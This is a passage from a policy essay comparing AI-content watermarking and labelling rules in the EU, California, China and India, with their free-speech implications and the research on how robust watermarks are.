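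In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested two of the assumptions. They altered texts through up to 1,000 steps, then used language models to identify which of two originals each version came from. The models were correct in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts could still be traced to their originals. Automatic judges of quality were unreliable, and the best scored 77% on a standard accuracy measure. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but in only about 10% after people rejected the versions that had become worse.

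These results show that the 2023 attack was much less practical than its proof might suggest, but watermarks may still be easy to remove by other means. A paraphrase can lose the watermark and still be easy to trace to its original by topic and argument, as happened with most of the SynthID-Text samples that GPT-4o-mini rewrote. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text. Zhang and colleagues expected better AI to help attackers more than defenders, because it would edit and judge more skilfully. Models have improved greatly since both studies.

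A separate proof in *CLUE-MARK* (2024), a study of image watermarks, shows that a stricter goal is impossible: no scheme can reliably accept marked images, reject unmarked ones, be undetectable without the key and survive every change that preserves quality. A watermark can still be useful if its designer gives up at least a little of one property, but no scheme could satisfy a law that required all four without exception.

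### Does a weak mark protect speech?

Weak watermarks have an advantage for people who fear censorship, because a government that tried to find AI-written criticism by its watermark would miss most paraphrased leaflets and nearly all translated ones. Removing a watermark is also becoming easier for people without technical skills. CREATe, a legal-research blog, reports that a developer released a tool for removing Claude's watermark soon after Anthropic announced the watermark.

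The protection is uneven, though, because people who do not know about the mark or see no reason to hide it remain easy to catch. A resident who openly uses a chatbot to improve a complaint may be flagged while an organised propaganda group is not. Widespread evasion would also let officials choose whom to pursue, as it did with the unlicensed presses of the 1660s.

If watermarking fails, legislators may also turn to harsher rules. When people avoid the watermark by running their own models, a government can argue for banning or licensing such models, which would restrict the tools of people who have done nothing wrong. If rewriting a text defeats the detector, a government can argue that officials should judge texts by their style or by the harm they might do, which would be content control.

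Supporters of stronger watermarks can argue that reliable identification would remove the excuse for controlling every model in advance. They are partly right, since the case for such control would be weaker if a state could trace fraud after it happened. But a watermark that survived translation would also help a censor track a forbidden argument across languages, and a government that wanted to suppress criticism would be unlikely to give up its other powers because detection had improved.

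Zhang and colleagues were pessimistic about watermarking, but they thought weak watermarks useful for preventing AI text from accidentally entering training data and for catching people who make little effort to hide their use of AI. A law with those aims can tolerate many missed texts, but one that promises to identify all AI writing will visibly fail, which will give its sponsors a reason to ask for wider powers.

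## Which outputs must be marked, and whether subject matter decides it

A legislature that relies on marks, even weak ones, has to decide which outputs must carry them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two duties that differ in scope. Article 50(2), the marking duty, requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic output regardless of its subject. Article 50(4), the labelling duty, requires deployers to add a visible label to deepfakes and to AI-written text that informs the public on "matters of public interest". Because the labelling duty depends on what the content shows or discusses, it is content control as well as provenance control, whereas the marking duty is provenance control alone.

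### The marking duty

The marking duty covers text, images, audio and video. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must make their output detectable as AI-generated, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This qualification matters for text because paraphrasing easily removes a watermark.

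The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, set out its reading of the article. They are not binding, but national regulators will probably follow them. They say that the marking duty depends on how content was made, not on who made it, and tell providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose.

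Several kinds of output need no mark:

- single words, image captions and other very short outputs;
- source code, including the comments in it;
- messages that pass only between machines;
- technical documents that stay inside a company, under certain conditions;
- existing material that the AI system has only corrected or polished.

None of these exclusions depends on subject matter. An official may have to compare a text before and after editing to see whether the AI system changed its "meaning, style or intent", but the comparison measures the size of the change, not the merit of the opinion. If a supporter of the harvest plan uses AI to remove a speck of dust from a photograph of the grain store, the picture needs no mark, but removing a person would require one if that changed what the picture conveyed.

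The Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark, even though the system chooses every word. EU law therefore does not require Anthropic to watermark the leaflet that the resident wrote in Polish and had Claude translate. The translation will probably carry Anthropic's watermark anyway, so a reader who finds it cannot assume that the law required it.

### The labelling duty

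The duty to label pictures and recordings depends on what they show. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission reads "existing" to include people and places that could plausibly exist. A synthetic video of a politician giving a speech needs a label, but a video of mice arguing about cheese does not. The deployer's intention is irrelevant. The provider's invisible watermark does not satisfy the duty, since viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools.

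The duty applies to text that meets three conditions. The text must be published, meaning that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. It must aim to inform them, which includes giving them opinions. And it must concern a matter of public interest. The Commission's list includes politics, public services, justice, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. Local matters count too. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, so the farmers' union's leaflets on the harvest plan are clearly covered.

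This long list leaves out fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions and a chatbot's answer to a single user, but it covers most of what a campaigning group publishes. Its breadth makes it harder for an official to single out one awkward topic. It also means that publishers must label nearly all unreviewed AI writing about public life, but not entertainment or most advertising.

The concession for satire covers only deepfakes. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The law firm Stephenson Harwood stresses in its *EU AI Act Update* that the Commission reads this strictly. The ordinary label applies if the audience might be unsure whether a deepfake is satire, and if a work both informs and entertains, as much political satire does, its informative side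 prevails. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, also found no detailed guidance on what the lighter disclosure should look like.

The concession does not cover text. If the union publishes an AI-written comic column mocking the harvest plan and nobody has reviewed it, the column probably needs a full label because it communicates an opinion on a public matter.

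The Commission defines satire as humorous work meant to criticise society, politics, business or public figures, so a comic fake that ridicules the council's leader fits the definition more easily than one that flatters the leader. The difference is small because the flattering fake may qualify as creative instead, and both need some disclosure.

### A recipe and a post about vaccines

Suppose the farmers' union runs a public website and uses a chatbot to write a recipe for barley soup and a post about vaccine safety, each about 500 words long. It publishes the post without checking it. Later, an editor with medical knowledge reviews the post, checks its facts and republishes it unchanged, and the union accepts editorial responsibility for it.

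| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the union label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | Yes | No |
| Vaccine post, unreviewed | Yes | Yes |
| Same vaccine post, after review | Yes | No |

The middle column is the same in every row. The chatbot company's duty arises when its system writes the text, and neither the subject nor a later review affects that duty.

The recipe needs no label because it does not inform the public on a public matter. That could change if the chatbot added a paragraph claiming that barley soup lowers the risk of heart disease. The page would then begin to resemble one of the Commission's examples of text that needs a label, a lifestyle article comparing the effects of diets on a disease. Subject matter therefore decides which of the first two rows applies.

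Viewpoint does not decide whether a text needs the label. A post urging readers to get vaccinated and a post urging them to refuse both need it if nobody has reviewed them, and both can lose it in the same way. The labeling rule is much closer to a notice rule limited to leaflets about public affairs than to the farming district's harvest rule, which forbade criticism.

The last two rows contain identical words. They differ in what the union did before publishing and who takes responsibility for the result. For the exemption to apply, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which means checking the facts at a minimum. A spelling check or a review by another AI system does not count. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The Commission also wants the name and contact details of whoever holds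 editorial responsibility, or of the relevant post, to be easy to find.

This last condition resembles an imprint because it gives readers someone to hold responsible. The union does not need an official's approval, so the condition is not a licence.

The review condition could nevertheless let regulators favour one viewpoint in practice. A market surveillance authority that investigates the vaccine post may ask whether the editor really checked the facts. If the authority believes that no competent person could have approved a post against vaccination, it may conclude that the review was a sham. The same authority may accept a careless review of a post it agrees with. To reduce this danger, regulators could ask for evidence that a review took place, such as notes and a date, without judging the reviewer's conclusions.

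One of the Commission's examples of reviewed text is a human-written article translated with AI support and then checked by a person. This suggests that an unchecked translation on a public matter needs a visible label, even though it needs no invisible mark.

### Does the exemption favour established publishers?

A newspaper already has editors, a legal department and a published address, and the European Commission lets media companies rely on their existing procedures to claim the exemption. A small charity may have to create a procedure and find someone qualified to carry it out. Critics argue that this lets established publishers use AI without disclosing it, while their smaller competitors must print a warning that may make readers trust them less.

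The European Media Freedom Act also gives media companies extra protection when a very large platform wants to suspend or restrict their content, as Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* explains. To qualify, they must declare, among other things, that they are editorially independent and do not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A newspaper with a review procedure can therefore avoid the label and gain some protection against removal.

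The reply is that someone is responsible for reviewed text. If the newspaper's vaccine post is false and harms somebody, the injured person knows whom to sue, and an editor with a reputation to protect has a reason to check the post before publication. Locke made a similar case for naming printers. The exemption also isn't limited to the press. The Commission's examples include an academic blog, a company's sustainability report and a public agency's safety warning, and Article 50 does not prevent a qualified individual from reviewing and taking responsibility for their own AI-assisted article.

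This reply justifies asking for a responsible person, but it does less to justify asking for expertise. A freelance writer who signs an AI-assisted post is legally responsible for it, just as a newspaper would be, but the post may still need a label if the writer has no medical training. The expertise condition therefore needs a separate argument, that a knowledgeable reviewer catches more errors. This is plausible for vaccines but harder to apply to politics, where it is unclear whose knowledge should count.

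The objection does not fit private individuals neatly, because people who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers. A resident can therefore post an AI-written attack on vaccines without reviewing or labeling it, and a newspaper can publish one unlabeled after review. The labeling burden falls on those in between, such as a small association, or a blogger who regularly earns money from posts and has no qualified reviewer. The exemption for personal use protects ordinary people's speech, but it also weakens the claim that labels tell readers where AI was used.

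The Commission considered a narrower exemption. Garina reported in June that, under the draft guidelines, individuals might have to label deepfakes they spread publicly on matters of public interest. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, which appears to describe the same draft, gives the example of someone sharing a deepfake of a local politician to criticise that politician's decisions. In the final version, deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media fall outside the deployer's duty. The draft would have made a private person's duty depend on whether they were talking about politics, so dropping that condition was a gain for political speech.

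### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Deployers got no extension, so a union that generated a vaccine post in July and published it in September had to label it unless someone had reviewed it.

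Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is whichever is lower, so a business with a turnover of €200,000 would face at most €6,000. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a limited enforcement role for its AI Office alongside the national authorities, mainly where one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

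The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, offers a recognised way to comply. Six independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later judged it adequate. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Signatories to the marking part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Those to the labelling part include the news site Delfi, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

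According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers that sign must normally apply two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark, but one is enough for free-form text because such text cannot carry metadata. They must offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together so that readers need not try each company's tool. Deployers that sign and rely on the editorial exemption must document their reviews.

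Signing is voluntary, but the Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own methods measure up, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. This puts considerable pressure on them to sign. But the pressure concerns methods of marking, and a signatory can still let its system argue for or against the harvest plan.

Neither the Code nor the guidelines fully settle how much AI involvement is enough to require marking. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, points to beauty filters, AI-written captions and extended backgrounds as cases that do not fit a simple division between real and fake. Sekwenz worked from a draft of the Code, and the final guidelines settle some examples but still leave many to case-by-case judgement. Cautious publishers may therefore label too much, and readers learn little from a label that appears on nearly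 everything.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law took effect on the same day as Article 50 but does not cover text. The legislature passed it as SB 942 in 2024, then postponed its start from January to August 2026 through a 2025 amendment, AB 853. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the law's definition of a generative AI system includes text generators, but its duties concern only images, video and audio. LexBlog explains that legislators removed the word "text" from the operative clauses but left it in the definition.

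The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) gives covered companies three main duties, which began on 2 August according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users the option of a visible disclosure that is clear and very hard to remove, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file.

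Other companies' duties begin later. Large platforms must preserve and display provenance data from January 2027. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build in provenance records from January 2028, although they may let users switch them off. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and Katz notes that each day counts as a new violation, so a company could owe about $1.8 million for a single violation that continued for a year. The rules may change, since legislators were already considering amendments when the first duties began.

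California's law requires nothing for the union's three texts. If the union used a large company's system to turn the vaccine post or the soup recipe into an AI-generated video, the file would need a hidden disclosure, but the union would not have to show viewers a label. The law is therefore similar to the EU's marking duty, except that it does not cover text, and it has no equivalent of the public-interest test.

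The law's omission of text leaves a large gap for anyone worried about AI-written propaganda. But it also avoids requiring marks where the technical evidence is weakest and where they would affect the largest amount of ordinary writing.

### How American courts classify such rules

An American court would first ask whether a rule depends on content. A neutral rule need only serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which the Supreme Court applied to Gilbert's sign rules and which few laws survive. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court added that a rule is not content-based merely because an official must read a sign to apply it. Austin's rule distinguished signs by whether they advertised something on the same premises. That reasoning would do little to protect the EU's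 public-interest test, because the test singles out topics such as politics and health.

California's election-deepfake laws show how a subject-based rule can fail. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, with an AI imitation of Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited people from maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material in the months around an election. It covered a fake of a candidate only if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election. The law therefore applied mainly to critical fakes, and often would not have covered one that made a candidate look heroic. The EU's labelling duty has no comparable condition.

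Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge applied strict scrutiny and found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. The law allowed parody only with a notice in lettering as large as the largest other text in the video, which the judge found would fill the screen in Kohls's case. In August 2025 the same judge struck the law down. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. The judge struck that down too because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, and did not decide whether it violated free speech.

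These rulings come from a single trial court and do not bind other judges, so anyone relying on them should check for later appeal decisions. They are still a strong warning to legislators who want to confine an AI rule to elections. Limiting a law to one subject can lead American courts to apply the stricter test, even if the limit looks like restraint.

### Compelled facts and unwelcome labels

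A label law can face strict scrutiny even if it covers every subject. American courts generally treat a compulsory notice as content-based because it makes people say something they would otherwise leave out. In the terms used for the farming district, the council's notice rule is pure provenance control, but an American court might still call it content-based. Although this is a difference in terminology, it determines which legal test the council must pass.

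The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. It reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, so the requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

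The Court limited this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), by five votes to four. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The majority held that the exception did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed clinics to state that they were unlicensed. The majority found this notice too burdensome even if the exception applied, since California had not shown a real problem and a two-word advertisement might need a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. But it said that it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

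The notice "AI wrote this leaflet" is shorter than the clinics' notice. It is factual if AI did write the leaflet, but not if a faulty detector attached it to a person's own work. Even when the notice is factual, the exception probably doesn't cover it, because the union's leaflet is political speech rather than an advertisement.

The most favorable precedent for labels on political material is *Meese v. Keene* (1987). A federal law regulated foreign agents who distributed what it called "political propaganda", and the Justice Department applied the term to three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films but feared that the term would damage his political career. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that the statute's neutral definition of the term could cover accurate material,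 and that Keene could still show the films and explain the classification to the audience.

The case supports the idea that readers can cope with extra information about a source. The dissenters thought the majority had ignored how people understand "propaganda", and Congress seems to have reached a similar view, since it replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995. The decision also supports AI labels less than it first appears to, because the notice that foreign agents had to attach did not contain the words "political propaganda", and the law did not make Keene say anything. A law that forced the union to print "AI-generated" on its own leaflet would raise the question of compelled speech much more directly.

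### FIRE's objection to disclosure mandates

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, opposes compulsory disclosure of AI use. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that the Constitution protects people from being forced to speak, even when the message is a fact or metadata. FIRE accepts exceptions for commerce, such as country-of-origin labels on meat, but does not think they can justify requiring disclosure for nearly all AI-generated media. It believes a law must address a particular problem and that these bills do not identify one. The bills it criticizes include one in Washington requiring hidden disclosures and a detection tool, much as California's law does. According to Katz, Washington has since enacted a provenance law similar to California's.

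FIRE also argues that labels can make deception worse. They cast suspicion on honest users, and dishonest users avoid them by using foreign tools or ordinary editing software. An unlabelled fake may then seem more credible because people expect fakes to carry labels. FIRE would prefer states to enforce existing laws against fraud and defamation.

The best answer compares a hidden mark in an AI-generated image to an origin label on meat. The mark is the manufacturer's statement about where its product came from. It does not change what the user's audience sees, and it conveys no opinion on the user's message. If the state can require a butcher to disclose the origin of beef, it can arguably require an AI company to disclose the origin of an image.

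Requiring a law to address a particular problem also creates a dilemma for legislatures. A court held California's law to the strictest test when it targeted election fakes, but FIRE objects that a law covering every subject, to avoid favouring any, has no specific aim. A legislature can avoid this dilemma by limiting the law by something other than subject, such as medium or company size, both of which California has used. There is also evidence of a real problem in the media California covers. Katz describes a fabricated audio clip that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, and an Ontario woman who lost her savings after seeing a deepfake advertisement.

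This answer works well for hidden marks on images and recordings, but much less well for a visible label on a political leaflet. The label makes the speaker alter the message itself, the commercial exception probably does not apply, and a state would struggle to show that the label prevents much deception. FIRE's point about unlabelled fakes also still applies, because a hidden mark helps only if people understand that its absence proves little.

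### The European test

European courts do not treat content-based rules as a separate category. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that restricts expression must show three things:

- the restriction has a basis in law clear enough for people to foresee its effects;
- it pursues an aim that the article recognises, such as protecting health or the rights of others;
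- it is necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate.

The EU is not a party to the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the corresponding right the same meaning, so the EU's Court of Justice would ask similar questions about Article 50.

The marking duty should pass legal scrutiny fairly easily. It does not restrict anyone's choice of subject, and protecting people from fraud and impersonation is a recognised aim. The main doubt is whether marking text achieves enough to justify the burden, which falls more on AI companies than on speakers.

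The labelling duty is more vulnerable to challenge. Its legal basis is clear in outline, but a publisher may struggle to predict whether a text concerns "public interest" or whether a review was thorough enough, and the guidelines that explain these terms are not binding. Its necessity is even harder to defend, because the European Court of Human Rights gives its strongest protection to political speech and debate on public matters, the same subjects for which the EU requires a label. Defenders can reply that deception does the most damage on these subjects, and that a short label leaves the publisher free to make any argument.

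Barata Mir (2025) argues in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* that regulators should apply Article 50 in the least burdensome way that achieves its purpose, because the duties can restrict expression. An industry association whose members would benefit from lighter rules published the paper, but the principle follows from the Convention's test. This principle would matter most in a case like the union's. If the union forgot to label an accurate post about vaccines, an order to add the label would be easy to defend, but a €6,000 fine would be much harder to justify, especially if the authority had ignored similar posts from the other side.

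## What happens to labelled, unlabelled and mislabelled material

The farmers' union can be fined under EU law for leaving the label off its vaccine post, but the law does not require the post to be hidden once it is labelled. Other governments and companies attach different consequences to a mark, which can change what a rule controls. Suppose the farming council keeps its notice rule word for word, but then orders the social network to delete any AI-written leaflet that an official considers harmful. Officials can now use the notice to find leaflets to judge, so residents who oppose the harvest plan have good reason to leave it off.

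### China's labels and clean-up campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published its labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2025) explains that AI services must add hidden metadata to their output, containing the provider's name and a content ID, and put a visible label on anything that might mislead the public. A chatbot can place the visible label at the beginning, middle or end of its text.

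Platforms must check what users upload and sort AI material into three groups:

- confirmed, if the file carries the hidden metadata;
- possible, if it has no metadata but a user reports it as AI-generated;
- suspected, if neither applies but a visible label or other evidence points to an AI tool.

The platform then adds a matching label and records the group in new metadata. This is more honest than a plain "AI" label because it shows when the platform is unsure. People who write like a chatbot still risk being put in the "suspected" group, and the new metadata may carry a platform's mistake to the next site. But no step in the sorting depends on the writer's opinions.

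Enforcement has targeted both missing labels and prohibited content from the start. In February 2026 the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, in what TechNode describes as a campaign against AI content without proper labels. The violations included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents. A fake earthquake report can break both the labelling rule and the rule against false information. The authorities did not say how many items had broken only the labelling rule, so the totals don't show how many people were penalised for a missing label alone.

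A case from April 2026 is easier to interpret because the CAC punished three platforms specifically for breaking the labelling rules (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). The measures included regulatory inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. These were mild compared with the removals in February, which suggests that false content, more than the missing label, may explain the harsher treatment of users.

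On 30 April the CAC began a much broader four-month campaign. Its targets included disinformation, violations of children's rights, distortions of classic literature and low-grade material that officials called "digital swill". According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), that last category covered muddled logic, "harmful values" and "distorted cultural narratives". The campaign also checked whether developers had registered their models.

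| Reported action | First phase | Second phase, to 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products penalised | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives separate figures for the two phases, which add up to more than 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts. These totals are even harder to interpret than February's because they cover more than labelling. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) lists incorrect labelling among the first phase's targets, alongside unregistered models, weak content filters and poisoned training data. The second phase concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children.

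A ban on "harmful values" is content control, and probably viewpoint control too, because an official has to decide which values are harmful. Under such a ban, a censor can remove an AI video that mocks a classic novel even if its creator labelled it correctly. The label also means the censor doesn't have to find out how the video was made.

The government's stated aims of preventing fraud and deception, protecting users' rights and helping the AI industry develop in an orderly way reflect real concerns. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that people in China produced more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. The offenders that the CAC named in September included accounts that had used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Few people would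 object to removing those accounts. The figures neither support nor refute the claim that China's labelling rule is only a pretext for censorship. To let outsiders judge, the CAC could publish how many items it removed only because they lacked a label, and how many of those it restored once the owner had added one.

### India's two duties

India put a labelling rule and a removal rule in the same instrument. The government announced amendments to its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They introduced the term "synthetically generated information" for artificially created or altered audio and visual material that looks real and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. The definition excludes AI-written text (Freshfields, *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, 2026).

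| | Labelling duty | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Realistic synthetic audio or visuals | A court order or official notice about unlawful content |
| Covers text? | No | Yes |
| Covers material made without AI? | Only if someone altered it by other digital means | Yes |
| What the platform must do | Show a clear label and, where feasible, embed a permanent identifier | Remove the content within three hours |
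| Kind of control | Provenance | Content |

Under the labelling duty, the largest platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label any synthetic material. The identifier is used to trace the computer system that made or changed the file, and platforms may not let anyone remove it. The government first proposed that a label fill at least 10% of a picture, but dropped this requirement from the final rules.

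The removal duty already existed, with a limit of 36 hours. It covers anything that is illegal under any Indian law (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). If the farmers' union were Indian and posted a synthetic video of the council's leader, the video would need a label. If an authorised official then decided that the video was unlawful, the platform would have three hours to remove it, whether or not it was labelled. A resident's handwritten leaflet would never need a label, but the same official could have a photograph of it removed within the same three hours.

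The amendments also combine provenance control with content suppression. Services for making synthetic media must try to prevent certain content, including false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. Freshfields lists exceptions to the definition of synthetic material for routine editing, document preparation and accessibility, but none for satire, which has lighter disclosure requirements in the EU. A realistic parody of a minister therefore needs an ordinary label, and it could still be suppressed if officials don't consider the label enough to prevent deception.

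### Why platforms remove too much

Platforms in India have "safe harbour", a legal immunity for what their users post. They risk losing it if they break the rules, but according to the legal news site Bar and Bench (2026), removing synthetic material in compliance with the rules does not put it at risk. Leaving a doubtful post up is therefore riskier for a platform than deleting it.

Suppose a post earns a platform one dollar, and liability for it could cost $100,000. A platform that cares only about money will delete the post if it thinks the chance of liability is greater than one in 100,000. Three hours is too short to get a court's opinion, and often too short to ask the person who wrote the post. The platform therefore decides alone, though the writer may care far more about the post.

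The threat of losing immunity can also discourage a platform from removing posts. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for briefly removing one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). A committee's warning does not take the immunity away, but such warnings may lead a company to remove ordinary users' posts quickly and the prime minister's hardly ever.

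Takedown notices in India have become easier to send. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act, which the government may issue only on specified grounds, from notices under Section 79, which can concern any unlawful content. The Supreme Court upheld the Section 69A route in 2015 because its grounds were narrow and officials had to give written reasons and hear affected speakers. The Section 79 route has grown since 2023, when the government let federal and state agencies, including the police, send notices. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities.

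*‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes two notices that police inspectors sent to X about posts by Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist. One post showed a Hindu nationalist activist announcing a plan to perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. Gupta said senior officers in both districts knew nothing about the notices when he contacted them.

### One notice, many deletions

The February amendments also require large platforms to find and remove content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed. One notice can now lead to thousands of deletions without an official looking at any of the copies. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies,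 not to the volume of legal requests.

A large number of restricted items is weak evidence of political censorship. Meta restricted 20.6 million items in Indonesia, more than in India, and says that over 20 million of them concerned gambling. The Indian figure also does not show how many items were synthetic, because the matching duty covers every kind of content.

The youth wing of the Congress party, Modi's main opponent, asked the Delhi High Court in November to strike down the matching rule. Its petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. According to the petition, the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common, and none of Meta's notices cited a court order or a government direction. A badly adjusted matching program could perhaps produce this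 result without anyone intending it, but the party would still lose its audience. The rules require human oversight of these tools and regular checks for accuracy and bias, but if the petition is right, the checks have not worked.

Meta says it is neutral between parties and is following the law. It opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site, has brought a challenge over two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and on 19 November the same court formally asked the other side to respond. In a third case, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the court adjourned the comedian's challenge in September without setting a new date. Kamra is challenging both the rules and the website through which officials send notices.

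Satirists have already had Instagram accounts restricted or made unavailable. Sinha reports that Instagram's automated systems restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a political cartoonist, from September to October. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement with 24.8 million Instagram followers, was temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July. The movement's founder blamed Modi for the loss of access.

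Neither report links these restrictions to a missing AI label, so they are evidence against the removal power, not proof that labelling silences comedians. But anyone judging the amendments has to consider both the labelling and removal duties, because a government can present the amendments as a measure against deepfakes even though their most powerful clause applies to every cartoon.

### What platforms do by choice

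Private companies also decide what happens to marked material, even where no law requires them to. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated material in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them in September 2026 and waited 24 hours. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable sign of their origin.

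| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| All | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Every uploaded file showed a person walking down a street and none concerned politics, so the gaps in labelling look technical. For example, TikTok and YouTube did not label the files from OpenAI's tools, although Instagram and X did. The platforms also removed most of the original signals from the files, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers can read. A user who downloads a picture and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on an unmarked copy.

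The researchers had also collected 10,722 public posts in late August, mostly on subjects such as war, floods and politicians, and examined 500 by hand. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified carried a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The exact percentage is uncertain because the sample was small and even experts cannot always recognise a deepfake, but viewers on these platforms cannot treat an unlabelled video as genuine.

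Labelling is also milder than most of the actions that Instagram reports to the EU. Large platforms must enter their moderation decisions in a public EU database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that in 99.97% of these the company had removed the material or demoted it (shown it to fewer people). Users cannot search the database for labelling decisions, so the count may leave out harmless pictures that only received a label, and it does not show that Instagram hides nearly all AI content.

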